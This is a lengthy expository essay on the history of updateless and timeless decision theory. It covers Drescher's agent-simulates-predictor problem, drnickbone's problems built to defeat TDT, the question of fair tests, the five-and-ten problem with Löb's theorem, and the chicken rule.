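Drescher proposed his problem, "agent simulates predictor", on the closed email list in April 2010. Vladimir Slepnev, a regular contributor to LessWrong, included it in a list of open problems there later that year and gave it a post of its own in 2011. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor:

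1. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail. It relies on knowing what decision theory the agent uses and how much computing power it has.
2. The agent can simulate the predictor completely, so it works out what the predictor has done.
3. Having deduced the prediction, the agent gives it a probability of 1, whichever act it considers. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one, so it takes both.
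4. The predictor can follow this reasoning without running the simulation. It predicts that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the large one empty.

The agent leaves with $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might still have treated the prediction as dependent on its own choice, taken one box and received $1,000,000.

UDT1.1 doesn't solve this problem. It chooses a response to every input before considering which input has arrived, but the agent calculates the prediction rather than receiving it as an input. UDT lets an agent use everything it can calculate when it judges a policy, so the agent is updateless only about what it observes.

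An obvious fix is for the agent not to simulate the predictor. One participant in a 2010 discussion answered that the existing formal versions of UDT had no concept of "stop thinking", and that a special rule for this one problem could not replace a general theory. Another participant said there was nothing to fix, because the predictor's output doesn't depend on the agent's decision, so the predictor might as well be a rock with "two boxes" written on it. Someone replied thirteen years later that a rock would be the same for every agent, whereas this predictor reasons about the agent's decision theory and leaves the box empty because it knows what an agent of that kind does with its extra computing power.

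The same weakness could cost a powerful agent money in bargaining. Suppose two players each write down a demand for a share of $10, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than $10. Two equally powerful agents might each ask for $5. But a much weaker player can ask for $9, knowing that its opponent will work this out and ask for only $1.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version using two proof systems. One is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The other is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that everything PA proves is true. The predictor fills the large box only if it proves that the agent will take that box alone. The agent looks for a proof that some act leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and does the first act for which it finds one.

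Suppose the agent can search all proofs in PA, while the predictor searches proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length. If the box is full, the agent can prove this by repeating the predictor's limited search. It then proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both leads to $1,000, finds nothing better, and again takes both. The predictor has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so it leaves the box empty.

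The result changes if the agent and the predictor exchange proof systems. The agent, now using ZFC with a limit on proof length, can prove that it takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. Since the predictor fills the box exactly when PA proves this, the agent can prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent won't find a proof of a better outcome, so it takes one box and gets the million. It does well because it can prove that the prediction will be correct without first learning what the prediction is.

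A commenter pointed out that the agent limited to PA can't know that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and so can't prove that the predictor is reliable. One could therefore argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. The problem doesn't depend on the limit on proof length. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* gives both parties halting oracles, imaginary devices that can tell whether a program will ever stop. The agent's oracle is powerful enough to foresee the prediction, and the agent still takes both boxes.

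The post with the two proof systems also shows how easily people on a forum can repeat earlier work. Slepnev commented that the losing case was very similar to his own post from 2011. The poster had quoted Drescher's problem from that 2011 post, but admitted to having somehow skipped the post's second half and added a credit.

### Committing before thinking

If extra thought harms the agent, it could settle its policy before thinking much. A comment under *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* describes an agent that commits "early in logical time", meaning at a stage of reasoning that even a weak predictor can reproduce. The agent would commit to taking one box, the predictor would foresee this, and the agent would still take one box after working out that the box was full.

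A variant of Drescher's problem makes the time limit explicit. The predictor runs the agent's program for N steps, and if the program hasn't finished by then, the predictor assumes that the agent will take both boxes. The agent can win by deciding within N steps to take one box, but it has to recognise early on that more reasoning would cost it a million dollars.

Demski turned early commitment into a definite procedure. Writing as abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he used a logical inductor, an algorithm Garrabrant and others had introduced the year before. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements as if they were prices in a market where simple programs trade, and the probabilities improve the longer it runs. Demski's agent can run the inductor for n steps, but it chooses a policy using the inductor's beliefs after a much smaller number of steps,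 f(n), which might be the logarithm of n. The policy specifies how to act on the beliefs the inductor will have after n steps.

In Drescher's problem, the predictor has time for g(n) steps, fewer than n. If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can reproduce the agent's choice of policy and respond to it. The agent doesn't yet know the prediction when it chooses, so it can see that a policy of taking one box will get the box filled. If the amount of money in the box is proportional to the predictor's confidence that the agent will take one box, the agent does best to take one box every time. If the predictor instead fills the box whenever its confidence is at least 95%, the agent can do slightly better by taking both boxes almost 5% of the time.

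Demski nevertheless called policy selection "just a dirty trick". The agent must choose its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the fact it should not react to, and the procedure does not specify when that is. The trade-off is clearest in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi in place of the coin. A UDT agent should pay even if the digit is fairly easy to compute. But the easier the digit is to compute, the earlier the agent must choose its policy, and the stranger the possibilities it will take seriously. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on the forums, asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the beginning and decide at once. Demski replied that a logical inductor's first beliefs are too poor for it to recognise them.

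More than six years later, commenters were still discussing the right moment to choose. Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use its early beliefs to decide how to use somewhat later beliefs, and then use the later ones to choose the act. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the question, answered that extra stages would not remove the trade-off between learning too little before choosing and learning too much. He argued that no general rule can find the right moment without advance knowledge of which information will matter. His argument is convincing about general rules, but it doesn't rule out that a designer could find a function f that works well on the problems an agent is likely to meet.

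*One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* questions how much weight problems like these deserve. Real predictors are usually imperfect and predict some algorithms better than others, so an agent might gain more from being simple and easy to predict than from choosing perfectly in the cases decision theorists discuss.

### Whether an updateless agent would keep its design

The repair to Dai's own counterexample has held up, but it takes a great deal of computation. An agent that acts before each of ten observations, with two possible acts and two possible observations each time, can face 1,023 situations. It therefore has to compare 2 to the power of 1,023 policies, a number with 308 digits. No shortcut works in every environment, because for any policy there is a possible environment that rewards only that policy. Recent work on a version called UDT1.01 therefore returns to choosing one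 act at a time. The aim is to identify environments where an agent can judge the effect of each act without knowing all its other choices.

Demski and colleagues also return to UDT1 because they study "tiling", which means that an agent with certain properties has no motive to change them. Causal decision theory (CDT) doesn't tile in Newcomb's problem, since a CDT agent would rather become one that takes one box. Updateless agents ought to do better, because they already act as they would have wanted to commit to acting. But as far as Demski and colleagues knew, nobody had published a proof of this in the sixteen years since Dai's first post.

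Their short proof for UDT1.1 assumes that the environment is fair, meaning that an agent's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another that produces the same behaviour without the rewriting, so it earns just as much. A UDT1.1 agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has fixed all its actions in a single calculation and never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't foresee. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking in each situation.

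A UDT1 agent has to trust its other decisions, but the proof for UDT1 also assumes that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each act in that policy, taken singly, also looks at least as good as the agent's own act. The red and green button problem violates this assumption. Pressing green twice is the better policy, but a single press of green looks worse to an agent that expects to press red on the other attempt. So the theorem covers UDT1 only where Dai's bug doesn't arise, and Demski and colleagues themselves call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

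They replace it with narrower conditions in a third theorem. The agent knows that its later acts will follow the UDT1 rule but not which acts they will be, and each change it can make to itself affects only one response. The agent must still estimate how good its best act will be as accurately as if it already knew the act. They compare this to a chess player who knows how good the next move will be before finding it. They present all three results as sketches.

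This does not yet cover the agent in Drescher's second problem, which learns by calculating. UDT judges everything from the agent's prior, which here is the set of beliefs it held before it had done much thinking, and those can be almost arbitrary. Demski and colleagues would like this agent to treat calculation as their agent treats the practice tosses, and use what it works out unless it has a good reason not to. It isn't clear how to state that requirement. An ordinary UDT agent has a definite list of possible observations, but there is no obvious list of the things an agent might come to believe by thinking longer. They suggest treating the agent's complete state of belief as the observation. They expect that further conditions on its reasoning will produce a theorem, but have not proved one.

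Dai has become less confident in the theory as a whole. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he writes that he is "really not sure" whether UDT is on the right track. One reason is that early commitment becomes a race when several agents attempt it. In a game of chicken, each driver gains by being the first to commit to not swerving, so each has a reason to commit after as little thought as possible, and both may do so. Another reason is that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code and work out how its decisions are linked to those of others, which people can't do. He suggests that MIRI might have interested more philosophers if it had presented this work as a source of new puzzles instead of presenting functional decision theory as a clear advance. As far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the problems he listed. By then he had mostly stopped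 working on them and turned to how people make progress in philosophy at all.

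## Problems built to defeat a given theory, and what counts as a fair test

Much of the case for timeless decision theory (TDT) is that its agents leave Newcomb's problem richer than agents using causal decision theory (CDT). Causal theorists blame the predictor for this, so anyone who cites the winnings as evidence for TDT needs a way to tell a fair test from a rigged one. Yudkowsky's 2010 report offers a definition of a fair test. Two years later, the LessWrong user drnickbone posted *Problematic Problems for TDT*, which describes two problems that seem to meet this definition but on which TDT agents do worse than CDT agents.

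### Yudkowsky's definition

A predictor might leave the box empty for one kind of agent, whatever that agent chooses. Yudkowsky would not count the agent's poor result against its decision theory. He wanted problems in which agents who make the same decision get the same payoff, however they reach that decision. An agent that always takes the first option in alphabetical order should do exactly as well as a careful reasoner who takes the same option.

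Yudkowsky calls a problem "decision-determined" if the mechanism that produces the payoffs depends on no property of the agent except its "decision-type", meaning what it chooses, or would choose, in a decision it actually faces. He defines the term by the mechanism because past results can't show whether a problem is of this kind. Suppose that everyone who has taken vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who has taken vaccine B was ill for a month. Perhaps only people with one genotype have tried B, and people with another would be ill for just a day. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined if the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take. Nozick's original version isn't, because his predictor also leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin.

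CDT agents do best on a narrower class of problems, in which payoffs depend only on what the agent has already done. A causal theorist could insist that only these problems are fair, since people make decisions for their effects, not to impress predictors. Yudkowsky replied with Parfit's example of a stranded traveller. Real people guess what others will do from a blush or a stutter, and if their guesses are even slightly better than chance, an agent's disposition affects how they treat the agent. This is a good reason to take some predictors seriously, though it doesn't show that every decision-determined problem matters.

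Yudkowsky then imagined an agent called Gloria, who knows the payoff for each decision-type and picks the type with the highest expected payoff. If those payoffs are the same for every agent, nobody can systematically do better than Gloria. He intended a TDT agent to choose as Gloria does whenever it fully understands a decision-determined problem, so it should do at least as well as any rival on such problems.

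### Two problems for a TDT agent

In drnickbone's first problem, Omega announces that before the agent entered the room, it simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the simulated agent took both boxes. Box A always holds $1,000.

A TDT agent reasons that the simulated agent runs the same computation and will make the same choice. Taking only B is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both $1,000, so it takes only B. A CDT agent or an agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) can follow this reasoning, conclude that B is full, and take both boxes. Turning itself into a CDT agent wouldn't help the TDT agent, because the simulated agent would do the same and B would be empty.

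The second problem has ten numbered boxes, and the agent may take one. Omega has run simulations of a TDT agent and put $1,000,000 in the box that agent was least likely to take, or in the lowest-numbered of them if there was a tie. If the TDT agent favours some boxes over others, the prize goes in one it takes less than 10% of the time. The TDT agent does best to choose at random with equal probabilities, which puts the prize in box 1 and gives the agent a 10% chance of winning it. Any other agent can work this out and take box 1.

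| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| TDT agent | $1,000,000 | 10% chance of $1,000,000 |
| CDT or EDT agent | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 for certain |

The gaps can be much larger if Omega puts almost $1,000,000 in box A in the first problem, or uses a thousand boxes in the second.

Choosing at random usually protects an agent against being predicted. Nesov suggested a simpler game in the comments, in which Omega simulates the agent choosing between two boxes and puts $100 in the one the simulation didn't choose. An agent that tosses an unpredictable coin wins half the time, and no other agent can do better. In the ten-box problem, the rule for ties gives other agents an advantage over one that randomises. One commenter wanted Omega to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs, so that it couldn't recognise an exact tie. Drnickbone answered that Omega could treat the boxes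 as tied if their frequencies didn't differ significantly after, say, a billion runs.

### Whether the problems are unfair in disguise

The first commenter to object said that anyone can defeat a theory by naming it in the problem. For example, Omega could pay $1,000 to agents who choose alphabetically and torture everyone else. According to the commenter, the first problem does the same thing less openly. A program that is almost identical to TDT but that Omega didn't simulate could take both boxes and get the extra $1,000.

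Others replied that Omega never examines the agent in the room. It simulates a TDT agent, fills the boxes according to the result, and lets anyone choose. Another commenter objected that the agents still don't have the same information. Every other agent knows that it isn't the simulated one, but a TDT agent doesn't, because of the program it runs and regardless of what it decides.

Both sides could appeal to Yudkowsky's report, because it relies on two conditions that normally go together. The mechanism here refers to the agent in the room only through its choice, as the definition requires. But Gloria's guarantee also needs each decision to have the same payoff for every agent, and from a TDT agent's point of view it doesn't:

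| Choice | Payoff for a TDT agent | Payoff for any other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If a TDT agent's computation had a different output, the agent would get $1,000, because the simulated agent would also take both boxes. The argument about Gloria fails when the agent's own program is part of the mechanism. Drnickbone had therefore found a gap in the definition of fairness, but had not shown that a TDT agent should choose differently.

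Excluding problems in which Omega simulates a particular theory is an obvious patch, but a computation can be equivalent to simulating TDT without anyone having labelled it that way. Omega also needn't single out TDT. In a variant from the comments, Omega tosses a coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. The CDT agent takes both boxes and the TDT agent takes one, so B is full half the time. A real TDT agent averages $500,000 and a real CDT agent $501,000. (The commenter who described the variant gave the CDT figure as $500,500, which omits the $1,000 a CDT agent still gets when B is empty.) If TDT agents also took both boxes, B would always be empty and everyone would get $1,000.

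Another commenter thought this variant showed CDT agents making an expensive mistake. Agents of either theory average $499,000 more if they take one box, whichever choice the other theory's agents make. CDT agents come out slightly ahead because their two-boxing empties box B for both groups half the time, but only they collect the $1,000.

### Inspecting the code

If Omega shows the agent the simulated program, the agent might be able to tell that it isn't in the simulation. One commenter imagined two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, identical except for a line giving the program's name. Omega simulates Alice. The real Alice can't distinguish herself from the simulation, so she takes one box. Bob sees a different name in the code, concludes that he is not the simulated agent, and takes both boxes.

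Drnickbone worried that programs that distinguish themselves so finely would cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. The commenter answered that Alice and Bob could still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because each faces a program that differs from their own only in name. Their situations are symmetrical, so they should choose alike. In the box problem, Alice faces a simulation of a program identical to her own, while Bob faces a simulation of a program that differs from his. Their inputs differ, so they can make different choices. After a long exchange, another participant saw why Bob should treat the two cases differently and conceded the point.

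This strategy fails if Omega says only that it simulated some TDT agent, because Bob may then be the one in the simulation and has to take one box. It's also unclear how different two programs must be for the strategy to work. One commenter pointed out that a TDT program that first converted every sum into yen could still prove that it would choose as the simulated agent does. This brings back Drescher's question about when one computation depends on another. Drnickbone wrote a sequel on such strategies later in May 2012, but even the best of them can't help Alice, because whichever version of TDT Omega simulates will do worse than its near relatives.

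### A recipe for any theory

The ten-box problem can be adapted to theories other than TDT. A commenter replaced TDT with an arbitrary theory, XDT, and observed that an agent with enough computing power to simulate XDT could always find the prize. Another compared this to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent, computable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Adding that statement as an axiom produces a new set that leaves another true statement unproved. Similarly, a designer can add an exception to XDT for the problem built against it, but Omega can then simulate the amended theory.

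*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) uses a simpler problem. The agent may take a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise.

| What XDT permits | Payoff for an XDT agent | Payoff for an agent using a suitable rival theory |
|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $1,000 | $2,000 |
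| Only the opaque box | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

Whoever sets up this problem only has to work out what XDT recommends, which must be possible if agents can follow it. They don't have to predict anyone or know which theory the agent uses. The usual causal defence is that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem get more because the predictor offers them a full box. That defence doesn't apply here, because every agent faces the same boxes.

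One of two replies Skalse considers is that the agents still face different problems, because they have different beliefs when they choose. An XDT agent that knows its own theory can infer what it will do, and an agent using a rival theory will infer something else about itself. But requiring identical beliefs for a fair comparison would also exclude some versions of Newcomb's problem, where CDT and EDT agents who know their own theories can predict their choices and so form different beliefs about what is in the box. A TDT supporter who wants to keep Newcomb's problem as evidence against CDT therefore can't safely use this reply.

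The other reply is that XDT may be right to recommend the transparent box. Its followers get $1,000, and they would get nothing if XDT recommended the opaque one. But the rival agent who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 doesn't seem to be making a mistake either. The rational act would then depend on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse finds this hard to make sense of and suspects it amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems after all. Commenters had made much the same point about TDT nine years earlier, though Skalse's paper cites no forum posts.

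By early 2015, contributors to the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum had turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem that no single decision theory for agents that choose by searching for proofs does best on every fair problem. A companion result was more favourable to updateless decision theory (UDT). For each provably fair problem, there is a finite set of true axioms that, when added to Peano arithmetic, lets a proof-based UDT agent do as well as possible. The two results are consistent because the axioms may differ from one problem to the next.

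### Who ends up richer in the academic literature

Philosophers call the argument from money "Why ain'cha rich?", after a 1981 paper by David Lewis. Lewis conjectured that nobody could construct a case that turned it against one-boxers, but *Poor one-boxers*, a 2012 blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, comes close. One version has an infinite line of copies of the agent, each facing a small Newcomb problem. Each copy starts with $1,000 if the copy before it takes both boxes, and with $100 otherwise. One-boxers end up with $100 or $200, and two-boxers with $1,010 or $1,110.

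Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, gives a case in which EDT agents predictably do worse than agents using one version of CDT. A player called Chooser sees the result of a fair coin toss and publicly announces "Up" or "Down". A second player, Demon, then guesses how the coin landed. Demon can't see the coin but has accurately predicted what Chooser would say after each result, and guesses at random if Chooser's announcement gives nothing away. Chooser's payoffs are:

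| Coin | Chooser says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, any sensible agent says "Up". After tails, an EDT agent expects 44 from "Down", because Demon will have predicted it and will guess tails. It expects only 34 from "Up", the average of 40 and 28, because Demon will then have to guess at random. So it says "Down". But saying "Down" after tails means that its "Up" after heads also reveals the coin, so it gets only 40 after heads and averages 42 overall.

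Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT gives equal weight to the two predictions Demon might have made about tails. "Up" is worth 34 if Demon predicted it and 40 if not, while "Down" is worth 44 if Demon predicted it and 22 if not. The totals are 74 for "Up" and 66 for "Down", so the agent says "Up" after tails as well as after heads, and Demon can learn nothing from it. The agent averages 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall.

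Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is right, since its agents still do worse than EDT agents in Newcomb's problem. The example also depends on the payoff of 400. If it were positive but below 60, the EDT agent would do better on average, although neither agent would change its choices. The theories disagree only after tails, when the 400 is no longer available. An agent that compares whole policies would take the 400 into account and choose the more profitable policy in either case. So Weatherson leaves open whether supporters of functional decision theory (FDT) may use the argument from money.

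An earlier case from Ian Wells had already led to a dispute about fairness. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, objected that Wells's agents had different evidence about their own later choices. Weatherson replies that CDT and EDT agents in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs about what is in the box, so Ahmed's objection would exclude the problem that EDT's supporters rely on most. In the coin game, CDT and EDT agents have the same beliefs when they choose after tails.

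### What remains of the slogan

No theory's agents earn the most on every problem, so doing so can't be what makes a theory right. The later claim that FDT agents earn the most utility therefore needs some restriction. In a footnote to *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Skalse and say it is unrealistic to demand the highest payoff in all circumstances. They prefer to ask whether an agent loses money when it could have walked away without losing any. They argue that a CDT agent does this in a scenario called the Adversarial Offer. A problem that merely rewards users of some other theory doesn't produce this kind of loss.

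Some of the 2012 commenters suggested a weaker standard, that an agent should do as well as it can, even if other agents get more. If Omega gave every CDT agent a billion dollars for turning up and then offered everyone Newcomb's boxes, a TDT agent would still do better to leave with $1,000,000 than with $1,000.

This standard is reasonable, but it can't decide between TDT and CDT, because their supporters disagree about what an agent can do. In drnickbone's first problem, a TDT supporter holds that the agent could not have got more than $1,000,000, since the simulated agent would also have taken both boxes. A CDT supporter holds that box B was full and that the agent left $1,000 behind. To settle this, they would need to agree on how to evaluate a logical counterfactual. Comparing the agents' winnings had seemed to avoid that disagreement.

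Which problems agents will actually meet may matter more. Drnickbone asked whether anything like Omega was more likely to present an agent with Newcomb's problem than with a problem built to defeat a given theory. Commenters gave examples of situations like Newcomb's problem, such as negotiating with someone who can read an AI's source code, or trading in a market that already contains hundreds of near-copies of the same program. It's harder to think of a reason to simulate an agent that uses one theory and then offer the resulting prize to agents that use another. One commenter thought that because people don't know what problems an AI will face, they shouldn't build a fixed decision theory into it, but should make sure it can keep reasoning about decision theory as philosophers do.

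## The five-and-ten problem, in which an agent is misled by its own proofs

Supporters of causal decision theory (CDT) and timeless decision theory (TDT) could not agree on how to evaluate a logical counterfactual. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (August 2010), Vladimir Slepnev proposed using ordinary logic. He replaced the unspecified "mathematical intuition" in Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) with a search for proofs. His version was precise enough for people to prove theorems about it, and they found that some proof-searching agents choose badly.

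### An agent that searches for proofs

The agent is a program A inside a larger program U, which represents the world and returns a number, the agent's utility. A has the source code of both programs. (A program can refer to its own code by a standard trick called quining.) For each act a, it looks for a proof of a statement of the form

A() = a → U() = u

which reads "if I do a, utility is u". Once it has found one such proof for every act, it does the act with the highest u.

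Suppose U describes Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that runs a copy of the agent, A. The agent can prove from the code of U alone that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000, so it can choose one box. Nobody has to tell the agent about the copy, as long as the agent can prove that the copy gives the same output as the agent.

The problem comes from the logical meaning of "if". In logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Suppose the agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and will in fact take the $5. Then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. So is "if I take the $10, Santa appears", to adapt Slepnev's illustration. If the agent finds a proof that taking the $10 leads to nothing before it finds one that taking the $10 leads to $10, it will take the $5, which makes the misleading statement true.

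A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. An agent with a sound system can't overrate the act it does, because if it proves "if I do this, I get that" and then does it, the "then" part must be true. It can be wrong only about acts it doesn't do. LessWrong's wiki article *5 and 10* includes a version in which the agent proves that it will never take the $5, infers that the $5 would bring it any sum at all, and takes the $5. That could happen only if the proof system were unsound. The version in which the agent underrates the $10 is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require the system to prove anything false.

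### Löb's theorem

To show that some agents must find the misleading proof, people on the forums used a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove P itself. The system can therefore prove this "if" statement only when it can prove P anyway, though one might expect a reliable system to prove it for every P.

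In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant apply the theorem to a simple agent. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one amount and taking the $10 leads to a smaller amount. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds this proof or another that favours the $5, and takes the $5.
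2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. Therefore, if there is a proof of P, P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the agent and its world, so the proof system can reproduce it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Searching for longer doesn't help, since the argument works for any search that is long enough. Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated", because their agent treats the two bills differently. Any proof that ends its search leads it to take the $5. If an agent instead accepts proofs in favour of either bill, its choice depends on which proof it finds first.

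### Slepnev's program of March 2012

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that such "spurious proofs" were a problem for UDT. Nesov and a user called orthonormal asked for a formal version. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), supplied one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. In this version, a hostile program chooses the proof that the agent sees.

His agent A receives a proof and checks it. If the proof is valid and establishes that some act is best, A does that act, and otherwise it works out what to do by its own means. In his first attempt, the proof had to include statements about how A would respond to that same proof. No proof can be long enough to contain itself along with anything else. Slepnev therefore added a program Q that generates the proof, so that the proof could refer to Q instead:

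- The world U pays 5 if A does act 1 on receiving Q's proof, and 10 if A does anything else.
- X is the statement "if A does act 1 on receiving Q's proof, U pays 5, and if A does anything else, U pays at most 5".
- Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, and gives that proof to A.

Suppose X has a proof. Q will find it, and A will check it, accept it and do act 1, so U will return 5. That makes the first half of X true. The second half is true because A doesn't do anything else. The proof system can formalize this reasoning, so it can prove that if X has a proof, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, X does have a proof, and A gets 5 when it could have had 10.

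One commenter asked whether this meant the proof system could prove false statements, and later withdrew the comment. But X is true, because A does act 1. Nesov explained that an ordinary search accepts any proof it finds, while Q rejects the natural proof that another act is better and keeps looking until it finds a spurious one. He joked that this made an AI that only answers questions even more dangerous, since anyone who took its proofs seriously could be argued into anything.

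Nobody would give an agent a program like Q on purpose, but Slepnev also showed how a designer could create a bad search by accident. Suppose U performs a long calculation before it pays 10. The natural proof that another act is better must account for the calculation, so it becomes longer. The spurious proof can ignore that part of the program and stays about the same length. Making the agent look first at acts likely to have short proofs seems harmless, but it may cause the agent to find the spurious proof first. If U pays 0 after the calculation instead of 10, the same agent may choose correctly for a spurious reason, and testing only its choices wouldn't reveal the fault.

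Orthonormal asked whether an agent that searched for proofs itself, in order of length, could also be made to fail. Slepnev didn't know. Another user, gRR, tried to construct such a case by rewriting the world program. Slepnev objected that the agent might find a different proof first, and then a proof of the spurious statement wouldn't make that statement true. gRR tried to work around this, then conceded two errors. gRR's next version had a simpler proof, but gRR noticed that the world program would now behave the same way regardless of the agent, so it no longer tested the agent.

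In a final attempt, gRR gave the world program a stronger proof system, PA plus an axiom that PA is consistent, and offered an eleven-line proof that the agent would do act 1. Slepnev questioned the second line and gave an example in which that line seemed to fail. Nobody in the thread answered his objection. He had earlier told gRR that the proof lacked a central idea and that patching it would only introduce subtler mistakes.

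### The chicken rule

The main repair was public before Slepnev posted his example. Nesov had formulated it in April 2011 during discussions on the closed email list: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". In December, Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) used it in a complete agent. With a halting oracle, the agent can find out whether a proof exists without searching forever. Given a proof system S, it follows three steps:

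1. If S proves that the agent will not do some act, do that act at once.
2. For each act, find a utility u for which S proves "if I do this act, utility is u". If there is none for some act, give up.
3. Do the act with the highest u.

The first step is the chicken rule, which Slepnev called playing chicken with the universe. In the five-and-ten problem, S can prove from the world's code that taking the $10 yields $10. Suppose that S could also prove that taking the $10 yields nothing. Taking the $10 can't have both results, so S could prove that the agent won't take it. But then the chicken rule would make the agent take it, and S would have proved something false. So if S is sound, it can't prove that taking the $10 yields nothing, and the agent takes the $10. The agent never uses the chicken rule, but it chooses correctly because it would have used the rule if S had proved that it wouldn't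 take the $10.

Slepnev had just become a research associate of the Singularity Institute, and he wrote in a postscript that he hoped not to discredit it "by making stupid math mistakes in public". His post originally made the small mistake of saying that S would be inconsistent if the agent used the chicken rule, meaning that S would prove some statement and its negation. A reader called Misha pointed out that S would only be unsound, and Slepnev corrected the post and credited Misha. The difference affects what the agent can know about itself. Slepnev confirmed that S can't prove the part of his argument that rules out spurious values, because that part assumes that S is sound. Showing that the agent works therefore requires a stronger system.

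Slepnev made a larger mistake in the comments, where he argued in eight steps that his agent would fail against an opponent that cooperates only if the two make the same move, and asked readers to recheck the argument. A commenter named Douglas objected that one step was far too general, since it would also prevent S from proving that the agent makes the same move as itself. Slepnev added a note saying that Douglas had found a fatal mistake. He also acknowledged that the model gave no good answer to problems like "agent simulates predictor", or to prisoner's dilemmas between agents with different programs or payoffs.

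### Repairs without an oracle

No real machine has a halting oracle. Slepnev's earlier agents had searched for proofs up to a fixed length, and *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) shows how a variant can work with such a limit. This agent looks for proofs that an act leads to *at least* u, and does the act with the highest proven minimum. If the proof system is sound, the agent will get at least that much, so once it has proved that the $10 leads to at least $10, it can't take the $5. A spurious proof that the $10 leads to nothing does no harm, because the agent already has a higher minimum for the same act. But the agent must search long enough to find the useful proof. Slepnev had called such a limit "a magic constant", because nothing in the world program determines what it should be.

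The agent could instead consider the shortest proofs first and stop as soon as it has a value for each act. This works when the world program pays out the bill that the agent takes, since it's very easy to prove what each bill leads to. It fails if someone replaces the world program with an equivalent one that is harder to predict, for the reason Slepnev gave in 2012. One reader of the halting-oracle post suggested ignoring "if P then Q" whenever the shortest way to prove it was to show that P is false or that Q is true. Slepnev replied that people on the email list had already considered this, and that he could defeat it by changing the proof system to make some proofs longer than others. The agent's good behaviour would then depend on the exact order of the proofs, and nobody knew how to reason formally about that.

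Two years later, Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out what happens in a simpler case. The agent has a halting oracle and a fixed list of possible utilities for each act. It asks whether it can prove that the act leads to the first utility on the list, then the second, and so on, and accepts the first one for which there is a proof. It also knows the order of its own lists. Benson-Tilsen proved that its choice depends only on the true utility of each act and the first utility on each list. For the two bills, with ties going to the $10, the theorem gives results like these:

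| First amount tried for the $5 | First amount tried for the $10 | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $10 | $10 |
| $5 | $0 | $5 |
| $0 | $0 | $10 |

In the second row, if the agent found a proof that it won't take the $10, it would accept a value of $0 for the $10 and take the $5. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. In the third row, the agent makes the same kind of mistake about the $5, so it takes the $10 for a bad reason.

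Benson-Tilsen also proved that the lists guarantee the best result, whatever the true utilities are, only when every list begins with a value at least as high as any possible outcome. If the agent then proved that it won't do some act, that act would look at least as good as any other, which has much the same effect as the chicken rule. Agents of this type therefore have no real alternative to the rule.

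Benson-Tilsen still found the rule unsatisfactory. An agent that uses it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and might delete the rule if it could edit its code. The rule is also hard to adapt to an agent that reasons with probabilities, and agents that use it fail on Troll Bridge, a problem devised later.

### MIRI's work on tiling agents

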